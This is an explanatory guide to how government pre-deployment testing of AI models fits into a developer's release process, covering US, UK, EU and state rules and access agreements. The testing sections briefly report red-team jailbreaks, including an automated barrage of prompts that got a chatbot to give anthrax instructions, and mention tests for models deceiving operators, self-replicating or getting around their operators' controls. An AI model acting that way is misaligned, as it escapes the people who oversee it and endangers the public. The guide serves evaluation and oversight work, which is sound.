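# Fitting Government Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Models into a Developer's Release Process

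## What government pre-deployment evaluation is and where it meets a model release

Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of an AI model by an outside party before its developer releases it. When a government body does the testing, its staff get access to the model for a limited period, called the testing window. They measure what the model can do in areas such as hacking and biological weapons, try to get past its safeguards, and report their findings to the developer. Developers in the United States and the United Kingdom take part voluntarily and still decide whether to release the model.

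At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments and leading developers agreed that states should help test the most capable models before and after release. The US government announced its first agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI, and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, bringing the number of US developers with agreements to five. By then the US testers had completed more than 40 evaluations, by their own count in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, including some of unreleased leading models.

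### The government evaluators

An American developer deals first with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), industry's main government contact for model testing. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the commerce secretary announced its new name and purpose in a reform that NIST (2025) listed among its June announcements. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The wording matches a presidential order to rename AI as "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects at NASA. The May 2026 agreements use the name CAISI, which is still more convenient.

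CAISI is small and, at the end of 2026, unsettled. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The same story, from November 2026, reported that CAISI had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. A White House official had earlier blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for a plan to move three senior CAISI officials, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. NIST does list guidance from the renamed centre on handling incidents during training and evaluation, but that guidance is not a report of test results.

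The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is the larger operation. It has roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It has no regulatory power, and its researchers do not learn how companies train their best models.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) handles signals intelligence and defends classified networks. In June 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, made the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models have enough cyber capability to count as "covered frontier models". The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, differs from the other bodies because it enforces a law. It supervises general-purpose models under the EU's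 AI Act, with a code of practice to guide developers.

### The stages of a release

The developer first pretrains a neural network to predict what comes next in a very large collection of text, code and images, saving copies of the network, called checkpoints, along the way. In post-training, the developer trains the network further on worked examples, human ratings and tasks with checkable answers, until it follows instructions, handles tools and refuses some requests. This usually produces several candidate checkpoints that differ in skill and in willingness to refuse, and the developer's own staff run capability tests on them.

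Those results determine how much protection the model needs. Safeguards include refusal training, classifiers (separate models that screen prompts and answers), monitoring, and controls on who may have an account. The release candidate is the checkpoint the developer plans to launch, together with its safeguards and settings. Company leaders then decide whether to launch it, and to whom. In a staged release, they widen access in steps, from a few vetted users to the public. Anthropic stopped at an early step in April 2026, when it announced its model Mythos but kept it from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world.

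In practice, these stages overlap. Refusal training happens during post-training, and internal tests start on early checkpoints. A developer's engineers may also use a model in their daily work before any outsider sees it, which is called internal deployment, so a test "before release" can come after the model's first real use.

An outside tester can enter at several points, and each suits a different purpose.

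| Point of entry | What the tester works with | What it allows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| During training | An intermediate checkpoint | Early warning that the model has passed the previous best; time to prepare harder tests | Later training can add ability, and the safeguards do not exist yet |
| After post-training | A candidate checkpoint, often with some or all safeguards removed | A measure of what the model itself can do | Whether the launched model will behave the same way |
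| Once safeguards are in place | The release candidate | Attacks on the protections that users will actually meet | Little time remains for repairs |
| During a staged release | The model as vetted users have it | A last check before wide access | Some outsiders already have the model |
| After release | The public version and its updates | Comparison with later models; new tests when the developer adds features | The original launch decision, which is past |

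The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* proposes testing a model several times rather than once, whenever risk may have risen: when the model outperforms the previous best, when its developer adds web search or lets customers fine-tune it, or when outsiders discover a new way to get better performance from it.

The second and third rows matter most for a launch decision. A candidate checkpoint arrives early enough for the developer to act on a bad result, but the model may change afterwards. The release candidate is the right model to test, but it exists only shortly before the launch date. UK AISI has considered doing most of its work on an earlier "proxy" model that resembles the final one, though it called defining sufficient resemblance an open scientific problem.

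### What the testers look for, and how

Government evaluations focus on large harms that a model could enable more people to cause. In cyber tests, evaluators check whether a model can find weaknesses in computer systems and carry out a full attack. In chemistry and biology tests, they measure how much the model would help someone who wanted a weapon. Autonomy tests measure how well a model can carry out long sequences of actions without supervision. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed abilities that would make such a model hard to control, including deceiving its operators, replicating itself and adapting to human attempts to intervene. Evaluators also try to get past the model's safeguards, as someone trying to misuse it would.

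CAISI and UK AISI differ in the risks they cover. CAISI's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, commits it to "demonstrable risks" and lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, but not autonomy. UK AISI tests for autonomy and also studies how far models can manipulate people's beliefs. A developer most worried about loss of control will probably find the more relevant tests at UK AISI.

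The cheapest method is to run a set of questions through the model automatically. DualChem, which Scale AI built with CAISI, consists of 600 realistic chemistry questions that are dual-use, meaning their answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and told FedScoop, for its article *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, that they answered about half the questions correctly and the best answered about two-thirds. More worryingly, models that recognised a question as dual-use still answered it in most cases. Scale keeps the questions private because models learn widely circulated tests and then score above their real ability.

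Question sets reveal little about what a model can do with tools, and UK AISI warned against making strong claims from automated tests alone. For an agent test, evaluators connect the model to software tools and give it a multi-step task, such as finding a "flag" hidden inside a target computer system. The New York Times reported that in one exercise, models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network far faster than the 20 hours a skilled human would usually need. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that grading an agent by its final result, such as whether it booked a flight, can miss a huge mistake it made along the way.

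Two further methods need people. In expert red teaming, specialists use the model to follow a fixed scenario, such as the steps of a particular crime, or to pursue a broad goal and see how far they get with its help. Red teaming goes deeper than automated testing but covers less, and the testers usually try each scenario only once. In a human uplift study, evaluators compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. This comes closest to measuring what matters most, how much difference the model makes to a person, but it is too slow to run for every danger.

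All of these depend on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or fine-tuning. A model may fail a test because it lacks the skill or because the testers didn't find the right prompt. The AI Security Institute admitted that it was a long way from eliciting as much as a well-motivated attacker could. A test result is therefore a lower bound on a model's ability, so a low score is weak evidence of safety, particularly after a short test.

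### Why a developer would take part

The best reason for government evaluation is that it draws on knowledge the developer cannot get elsewhere. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon, an evaluator has to know which steps are hard and who is attempting them, and much of that is secret. The UK government argued for this reason that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters. CAISI's agreements support testing in classified environments, and specialists from across government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI leads the unclassified evaluations, while the June 2026 order assigns classified cyber benchmarking to the NSA and other security agencies.

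A developer's release schedule also needs time for repairs. Xander Davies, who leads a red team at UK AISI, told The New York Times that his team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. In another session, the team used an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax, which it had refused to do when asked directly. The team passes such findings to the company, which tries to fix the faults and reports back. UK AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, so a developer should expect findings.

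The public also gives more weight to a government's result than to a company's report on its own product. But government evaluation has drawbacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that participants may face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and their own red-teaming results, and that a government store of such details would attract attackers. Governments also have secrets to protect, and UK AISI was still working out how to tell a developer about findings that touch on national security.

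### Evaluation, licensing, private testing and audit

A government evaluation produces information about a model, and the developer may launch the model whatever the testers find. This differs from a licence, which a company must have before it can sell. The British government stated at the outset that its institute would not declare any system "safe" and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. In section 3(c) of the June 2026 order, the White House disclaimed any authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer can therefore decline to be tested, which the Congressional Research Service pointed out as a gap. It also noted that the same administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A government may therefore still interfere with a launch even when testing is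 voluntary.

An evaluation also does not certify a model. US regulators crash-test cars, publish the data and use it to set national safety standards. Frontier models have no comparable pass mark, and UK AISI considered the science too immature for one. A developer that announces "tested by the government" is therefore reporting only that testing took place.

Private evaluation firms use many of the same methods as government bodies, sometimes on the same models. Developers can limit these firms' access or stop using them, which is the usual objection to them. But a government body working under a voluntary agreement also depends on the developer's cooperation, so this difference is one of degree. Private firms differ more firmly in that they do not normally have a state's classified knowledge.

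An audit checks whether the company has the controls it claims and follows them, including who may approve a launch, whether the required tests took place, and who can access the model's files. A company can pass such an audit and still launch a dangerous model, because good records don't measure what the model can do. In December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They would also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January. In practice, the labels can overlap. The accord's auditor is supposed to "monitor model safety", which could well involve testing models. When a company says outsiders "reviewed" a launch, it is worth checking whether they had access to the model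 itself or only to the company's paperwork.

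## Finding out which evaluation requests and rules apply to a launch

A developer preparing a launch has to find out which governments want to test the model, which want only a report, and what happens if it declines. In the United States, it has to check two separate processes. CAISI tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks under its agreements with individual companies. Executive Order 14409 adds a process that covers only cyber capability and gives the main decision to the NSA.

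### What the executive order provides

Section 3 of the order required three departments to build the process within 60 days of 2 June 2026 by producing a benchmark and a framework. The departments were the Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA).

The benchmark is a classified procedure for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold at which the model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides whether a model has reached the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others. The White House told officials to share these assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may never learn how close its model came to the threshold. The order would not cover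 a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens, though CAISI could still test it.

The framework allows a developer to take three steps, all by choice:

1. It asks the government whether a model under development meets the designation.
2. If the model does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days. The terms cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and what officials may do with the model.
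3. It works with the government to select trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

In the order's second step, the access period of up to 30 days runs before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is itself the first trusted partner. Much of the press got the timing wrong. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* described access "before release", and University of Georgia's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* specified public release.

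For a staged release, this moves the start of testing much earlier. Suppose a developer wants to give a group of banks access on 1 March 2027 and open the model to the public on 29 March. A full 30-day government window would begin on 30 January, 58 days before the public launch. If the developer counted back 30 days from the public date instead, testing would start on 27 February, two days before the banks were due to receive the model. The order sets no length for the partner stage. The 30 days are a maximum, so the government may finish sooner.

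The order also sets no time limit for the first step. A developer that asks whether its model is covered could wait a week or two months for an answer, and section 5 of the order rules out any right enforceable in court. The only protection the text offers against a slow designation is that the first step applies to models "under development", so the developer can ask before it has a release candidate.

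Section 3(c), which rules out mandatory licensing, has a limited effect. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing scheme without a basis in statute anyway, and that the courts would quickly stop an attempt. The clause also applies only to "this section", so the government keeps its powers under other laws, including export controls.

### From 90 days to 30

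The White House had prepared an earlier version for the president to sign on 21 May. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed that draft in full. The draft's third section is almost identical to the final version's, except that it would have given the government the model for up to 90 days. Like the final version, the draft counted those days back from the model's release to other trusted partners, so a late change in the wording does not explain the press's mistake.

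Trump called off the signing on the day it was planned. David Sacks, his AI adviser, had reportedly told him the night before that companies were already cooperating, that federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary scheme might later become mandatory. According to another account, Trump cancelled because leading chief executives would be absent from the ceremony. It was also unclear whether a 90-day window would stop companies from sharing a model with allied countries that wanted to run their own tests, according to a source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026).

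It is harder to establish how short a window the companies wanted. PixelMind AI, an aggregator that credits Axios, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had pushed for something closer to 14 days. The same item dates the planned signing to "Thursday, May 22", but May 22 was a Friday, so the 14-day figure may also be unreliable.

Less than two weeks later, senior aides persuaded Trump that he could not put the matter off indefinitely, and he signed the 30-day version. A source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credited Sacks with the shorter window and voluntary testing, at a time when others wanted testing to be mandatory. But the May draft already contained the clause against licensing, word for word, so on that point Sacks seems to have defended the existing text rather than won a change.

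### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. On 4 August, officials briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The officials said they would not publish the framework but would hold a public event later that month to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

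Accounts differ on how much the leading developers knew beforehand. Constantin reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, while people familiar with the plans told Semafor that those companies had not yet seen the details. Both accounts could be true if the draft left the details out.

Outsiders know about the framework's contents from people who attended the briefings or heard about them. The fullest account is Axios' *Scoop* (2026). According to its sources, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities that presents national security risks, but does not clearly define the last two terms. The executive order sets a different test, which mentions only cyber capability and makes no exception for open models. A developer therefore cannot tell from public information whether its model is covered, and even the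 companies at the briefings may not have been able to.

The framework excludes open models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, and states that it does not restrict them after release. However, sources told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that the administration could add open models later. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, found that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model even if they wanted to. She also noted that the exclusion leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most.

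Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, although the order lets a developer ask about a model still in development. A developer could do both by requesting the designation early and handing over the model later, but no public document confirms that the government works this way. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, and no single agency runs it.

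During the review, the model would sit in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and "employees would be limited from accessing" it. Axios did not specify whose employees. Nolan took the phrase to mean the developer's own staff, which would make it a limit on internal deployment. If she is right, a developer whose engineers already rely on the model for daily work would have to plan for up to a month of restricted use, which could harm the developer more than the launch delay.

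A company that officials did not brief has a harder decision, because it would have to volunteer for a process whose terms it has not seen. The order names no single office for it to contact. CAISI is probably the sensible place to start, since it is industry's main contact for model testing. The company should ask whether officials consider its model covered, which event ends the 30 days, and whether its own staff can keep using the model in the meantime.

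### Federal proposals since October

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News reported on it again, and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown. The unknowns included which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Two other federal documents from the autumn cover related subjects, but not when a developer should submit a model for testing. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation, described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices cover cases where AI agents get around their operators' controls, and they include notifying the government. The White House accord of September concerns companies' internal controls and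 auditors.

A more direct proposal in Congress is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before first release and again after substantial modifications, along with information on training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological and radiological threats. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment.

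The bill would be much stricter than the order, but it would let a developer deploy its model if the government failed to complete the review by the deadline. The order gives a developer that wants to cooperate no such assurance about the designation step.

Two other House bills would affect a launch less directly. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a powerful system after an incident. It would cover systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier models under a civilian-led federal framework. Lau, Frame and colleagues reported on 1 December, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), that the bill's Democratic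 co-author, Lori Trahan, was reworking it and might proceed without her Republican partner.

All three bills were still in the House in late November. Democrats won majorities in both chambers that month. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expected them to press for safety rules on frontier models, but warned that divided government made the scope and timing of any law uncertain. A developer launching in early 2027 should plan around the order and watch the Gottheimer bill.

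### The dispute over secret criteria and voluntary testing

The NSA's director has the final say on which models are covered, under a standard the NSA helped write. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that this leaves no outsider with the expertise to catch a mistake. The order requires the director to consult other officials, but they belong to the same administration and several helped design the process.

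The Federation proposed bringing in federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already work for the defence department in secure facilities, and they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. This would improve the process by adding a second opinion without publishing the benchmark. However, the Federation acknowledged that it would take time, and it would add a stage to a designation process that has no deadline.

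The rules for choosing trusted partners are no clearer, since the order contains no criteria. Early access to a leading model is commercially valuable because a bank or software company can use it to repair weaknesses before its competitors know about them. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* raised the possibility that an administration could give early access to its own party's national committee and deny it to the other. No published rule would prevent this hypothetical case. The Federation wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it is also unclear whether a foreign government could qualify.

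In July, the Congressional Research Service identified practical gaps in the order. The order did not define a covered frontier model, provided no new money, and left unclear how agencies would divide the technical work. The service also warned that officials might set the criteria too narrowly or allow too little time to find the risks. The framework was supposed to settle some of these issues, but as long as it remains private, outsiders cannot tell whether it has.

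Some smaller developers told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that seemed "government-approved", even though the process does not grant approval. An exemption from review could then commercially hurt the companies it was meant to spare.

Critics have also questioned whether the process is voluntary. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public access, and OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 launch at the government's request. The left-leaning Center for American Progress and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) both concluded that companies now faced what amounted to licensing. Their argument is convincing about the pressure on the largest developers but weaker about the order itself, because the Commerce Department acted under separate powers that it would have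 had without the order.

The first argument for a voluntary process is that it was available immediately. Congress had passed no law, and leading developers were already submitting models to CAISI. Before the order, the James Madison Institute argued that a voluntary process could give the government the tests it needed without the power to hold models "hostage for political concessions". A company that cooperates willingly may also share more than one that complies under threat. But a voluntary process fails when a developer with a dangerous model declines to take part, which is why Gottheimer wants a statute.

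There is also a good case for classifying the benchmark. A published cyber test would show attackers which abilities the government considers most dangerous, and developers could train models on it, deliberately or not. Some of the tests may draw on secret knowledge of how foreign states attack networks. These reasons don't apply to the procedural rules, because the government could publish the steps, time limits and criteria for trusted partners without revealing any test questions. The framework is not classified, so the administration is choosing to keep it secret, and it has not publicly justified that choice.

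### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models placed on the EU market, wherever their developers are based. It sets the strictest duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations of computation. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, and must evaluate the model and reduce the risks it finds. The Act does not require the Commission's approval before launch.

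Developers can show compliance with these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's requirements by other means. The code's safety and security chapter covers four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

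Under that chapter, the developer prepares a Model Report that describes the model, the risk assessment and the safeguards, and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer must give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version first. The developer can launch without waiting for the AI Office to respond.

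The code also requires independent external evaluation, with two exceptions. A developer can skip it for a given risk if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the code's process, or if the developer searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The code's example of such a search is a public call lasting 20 business days, so a developer that might need this exception should start searching at least that long before it wants testing to begin. If it finds no evaluator, it must treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

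Under the code, a private firm or a university group can be the evaluator if it has expertise in the risk, has experience testing models, keeps information adequately secure and respects commercial secrets. A developer could therefore satisfy this part of the code without any state body testing the model before release, so "externally evaluated under the EU code" does not necessarily mean that a government tested the model.

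The Commission can itself request information and evaluate a model when it investigates compliance or systemic risk. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The United Kingdom

UK AISI tests models by agreement, and no British statute requires a developer to provide a model for testing. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, later proposed turning the companies' voluntary testing commitments into legal duties and making the institute independent of ministers. No bill to make these changes had appeared by September 2026.

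A British statute would guarantee access even if a company stopped cooperating, and it would apply equally to every company. The argument for waiting is that UK AISI has obtained early access to leading models without a statute, and that developers might delay a British launch or share less if the law compelled them to give access. Most of these developers are American, so a British statute could also achieve less if the US government opposed it.

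That opposition was a practical problem in 2026. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with UK AISI before release. It then reversed the request, according to a Telegraph story relayed by Reuters (*US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, The Business Times, 11 October). Neither the White House nor the companies had confirmed this when the story appeared. A developer that wants British testing during the American window should get written confirmation from its US contacts first.

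### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Developers must publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If lives are in immediate danger, they must report the incident to an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

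New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach to California's law from January 2027, requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither state requires a government test before release. However, a large developer's California report has to describe the outside evaluators' role, which makes it harder to be vague about their testing. For Illinois, the developer needs to check the enacted text of any frontier-model law separately, because its requirements may differ from those in California and New York.

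Congress could still override some of these rules. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties in areas such as risk transparency and third-party audits. Broadband Breakfast reported that Trahan's November outline would override weaker state laws but keep more protective ones.

| Jurisdiction | Trigger | Recipient | Timing | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Executive Order 14409 | The NSA's director designates the model under a classified cyber threshold | Federal government gets access to the model | No limit on designation; then up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Voluntary |
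| United States, CAISI agreements | The developer has signed an agreement | CAISI gets access to the model | By agreement, before and after release | Voluntary |
| European Union | The developer places a general-purpose model with systemic risk on the EU market | AI Office gets the Model Report; a qualified external evaluator, public or private, tests the model | Report due by market placement, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | The AI Act is binding; the code is voluntary |
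| United Kingdom | The developer agrees to testing | UK AISI gets access to the model | By agreement | Voluntary |
| California | The developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model | The public gets a transparency report; the Office of Emergency Services gets incident reports | Report due by deployment; incidents usually within 15 days | Binding; no government test |
| New York | A large developer operates a frontier model | The public gets a safety framework; the state gets incident reports | From January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | Binding; no government test |

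## Negotiating an access agreement with a government evaluator

CAISI and UK AISI test models under agreements with developers, and the best time to negotiate an agreement is before the model exists. Lawyers on both sides have to approve the terms, engineers have to set up accounts and secure connections, and any of the developer's staff who will hear classified findings need security clearances, which can take months. If a developer starts this work on the first day of a 30-day testing window and the lawyers need three weeks, the evaluators will have nine days left and will probably drop the slower tests, including most of those that need human specialists.

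Under a standing agreement, the developer and the evaluator settle the general terms once, then add a short schedule for each launch that names the model version, dates, tests and contacts. CAISI seems to work similarly, since NIST described CAISI's agreements as flexible enough to respond to rapid advances in AI.

### The instruments

A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend to do, usually without legal force. CAISI's predecessor used memoranda for its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described as non-binding. If a developer withholds a model under a non-binding memorandum, the evaluator cannot sue for access. The parties can sign one quickly and change it easily, but any promise of secrecy in it is also unenforceable.

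To protect confidential information, the parties need a nondisclosure agreement, a binding contract that defines what is confidential, who may see it, for what purpose and for how long. It does not oblige the developer to hand over a model.

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is a contract under US federal law for joint research between a government laboratory and an outside partner. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but not money. The partner normally keeps the rights to its own employees' inventions and gives the government a free licence to use them. The laboratory may not disclose the partner's trade secrets, and it can keep commercially sensitive results of the joint research confidential for up to five years.

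CAISI has a CRADA with Scale AI, the company behind the DualChem chemistry test. They announced the partnership in February 2025, according to FedScoop, and released their first benchmark in October 2026. A CRADA is therefore better suited to developing tests over a year or two than to evaluating one model before its launch. A developer that wants to do both will probably need a memorandum to define the relationship, a nondisclosure agreement to protect confidential information, and a CRADA to cover any joint research.

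### What is public about the existing agreements

| Agreement | Form | What is public | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| US with Anthropic and OpenAI, August 2024, later renegotiated | Memoranda of understanding | Announcements | "Major new models", before and after public release (2024 terms) |
| US with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | "Agreements", type not stated | Announcements | Evaluation before and after public release |
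| UK with Google DeepMind | Memorandum, not legally binding | The text | "Priority technical access" to frontier models |
| UK with OpenAI | Memorandum, not legally binding | The text | May include a new programme for sharing technical information |
| UK with Microsoft, May 2026 | "Agreement", type not stated | Microsoft's summary | Joint research on testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards |

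The text of the US agreements does not appear to be public. NIST attributed the renegotiation of the 2024 agreements to directives from the commerce secretary and to America's AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy, but did not say which clauses changed.

The announcements show a change of purpose. In August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described joint work on capabilities, safety risks and ways to reduce them, and said the US institute would work closely with its British counterpart on feedback to the companies. The May 2026 announcement focused on national security, added that the agreements would help the government understand "the state of international AI competition", and did not mention the British institute.

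On the day of the May announcement, Claims Journal (2026) noted that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, then the subject of two lawsuits, might complicate any evaluation agreement with the Commerce Department. But NIST's wording implies that Anthropic had already accepted new terms. If so, CAISI could still work with a company that was in court with another part of the government.

The British memoranda are easier to read but promise little. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* lasts 36 months, long enough to cover several generations of models. "Priority technical access" could mean access months before release or a few days before. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, cooperation "may include" a new information-sharing programme, and OpenAI makes "non-binding commitments to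 explore". The memorandum is also "without prejudice to any binding agreements", which leaves room for a separate contract that sets the working terms.

The developers' own statements reveal little about the terms of their agreements. SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute* reports that when OpenAI signed in 2024, Sam Altman wrote that it was important for testing to happen "at the national level". Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the planned research in some detail, but not how much notice Microsoft must give, how long CAISI may keep data, or who approves publication. The parties to the other US agreements have not published these terms either. A developer negotiating its first agreement therefore has no public contract to use as a template, and should ask CAISI for its standard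 draft.

### Notice and scope

The agreement must first define which models the developer has to tell the evaluator about. "Major new models", the phrase used in 2024, leaves that decision largely to the developer. A threshold of training computation would be easier to check, and large developers already track that figure for the EU and California. But it would miss a model that became much more capable through post-training, which may use little extra computation. A capability threshold, such as beating the developer's previous best model on agreed cyber and biology tests, corresponds more closely to the risk, but the evaluator has to trust the developer's own results. The safest clause would require notice when a model crosses either threshold.

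The event that ends the notice period matters as much as its length. Both US announcements refer to access before models become public. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 only to a set of US organisations, so a duty tied to public release might not have applied to it. An evaluator should ask for access before anyone outside the company gets the model, and could also reasonably ask for notice before internal deployment. Developers will resist the request for notice because their engineers often start using a model while it is still changing.

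A developer will usually prefer a fixed list of test subjects, which lets it prepare the right staff and lets CAISI find the right specialists in advance. But a fixed list could prevent evaluators from following up on unexpected results. Microsoft's agreement with CAISI covers tests that look for "unexpected behaviors", which would be difficult to list beforehand. The parties could name the main subjects and let the evaluator add others at short notice, as long as the additions don't extend the testing window.

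The developer should also ask what else the government may do with the results. Claims Journal noted that federal policy encourages regulators to "explore the use of evaluations" when they apply existing law to AI, so CAISI's work could lead to new enforcement. A developer that expects this may share less. It could ask CAISI to use the results only for evaluation and safety improvements, but CAISI probably can't promise that a regulator with its own legal powers will never request them.

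In Britain, the risk is more to government contracts. In January 2026, an MP asked what ministers could do to delay or prohibit the release of a model that UK AISI considered a serious weapons risk. In his written answer, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister named no power to stop the release itself, but gave the Procurement Act 2023 as an example of a law that can keep risky suppliers out of public-sector work. A developer could therefore lose government business over a bad result, so the agreement should specify whether UK AISI may pass results to procurement officials.

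### Confidentiality, ownership and deletion

The developer has information to protect, including the model's weights, design and launch date, and so does the government, including its test questions and sometimes classified knowledge. Executive Order 14409 provides for its own confidentiality terms, but only for covered frontier models, so a CAISI agreement still needs a full set of confidentiality terms.

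Public-records law limits how much confidentiality an agency can promise. Anyone can request US government records under the Freedom of Information Act, which has an exemption for confidential commercial information. The developer should mark documents that contain such information and ask for notice of any request, so that it can object before the agency releases anything. The British equivalent also protects commercial interests, but officials have to weigh them against the public interest in disclosure.

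Ownership becomes complicated when the two sides build tests together. Microsoft and NIST plan to develop shared datasets and procedures for assessing models. The government will want to use such tests on other companies' models, since testing one developer's models reveals little about the rest of the industry, and the developer will want to use them internally. Both can do so if the developer promises not to train on the material. Competitors may still suspect that a test built partly by Microsoft favours Microsoft's models, so it would help if CAISI kept some questions that no developer has seen.

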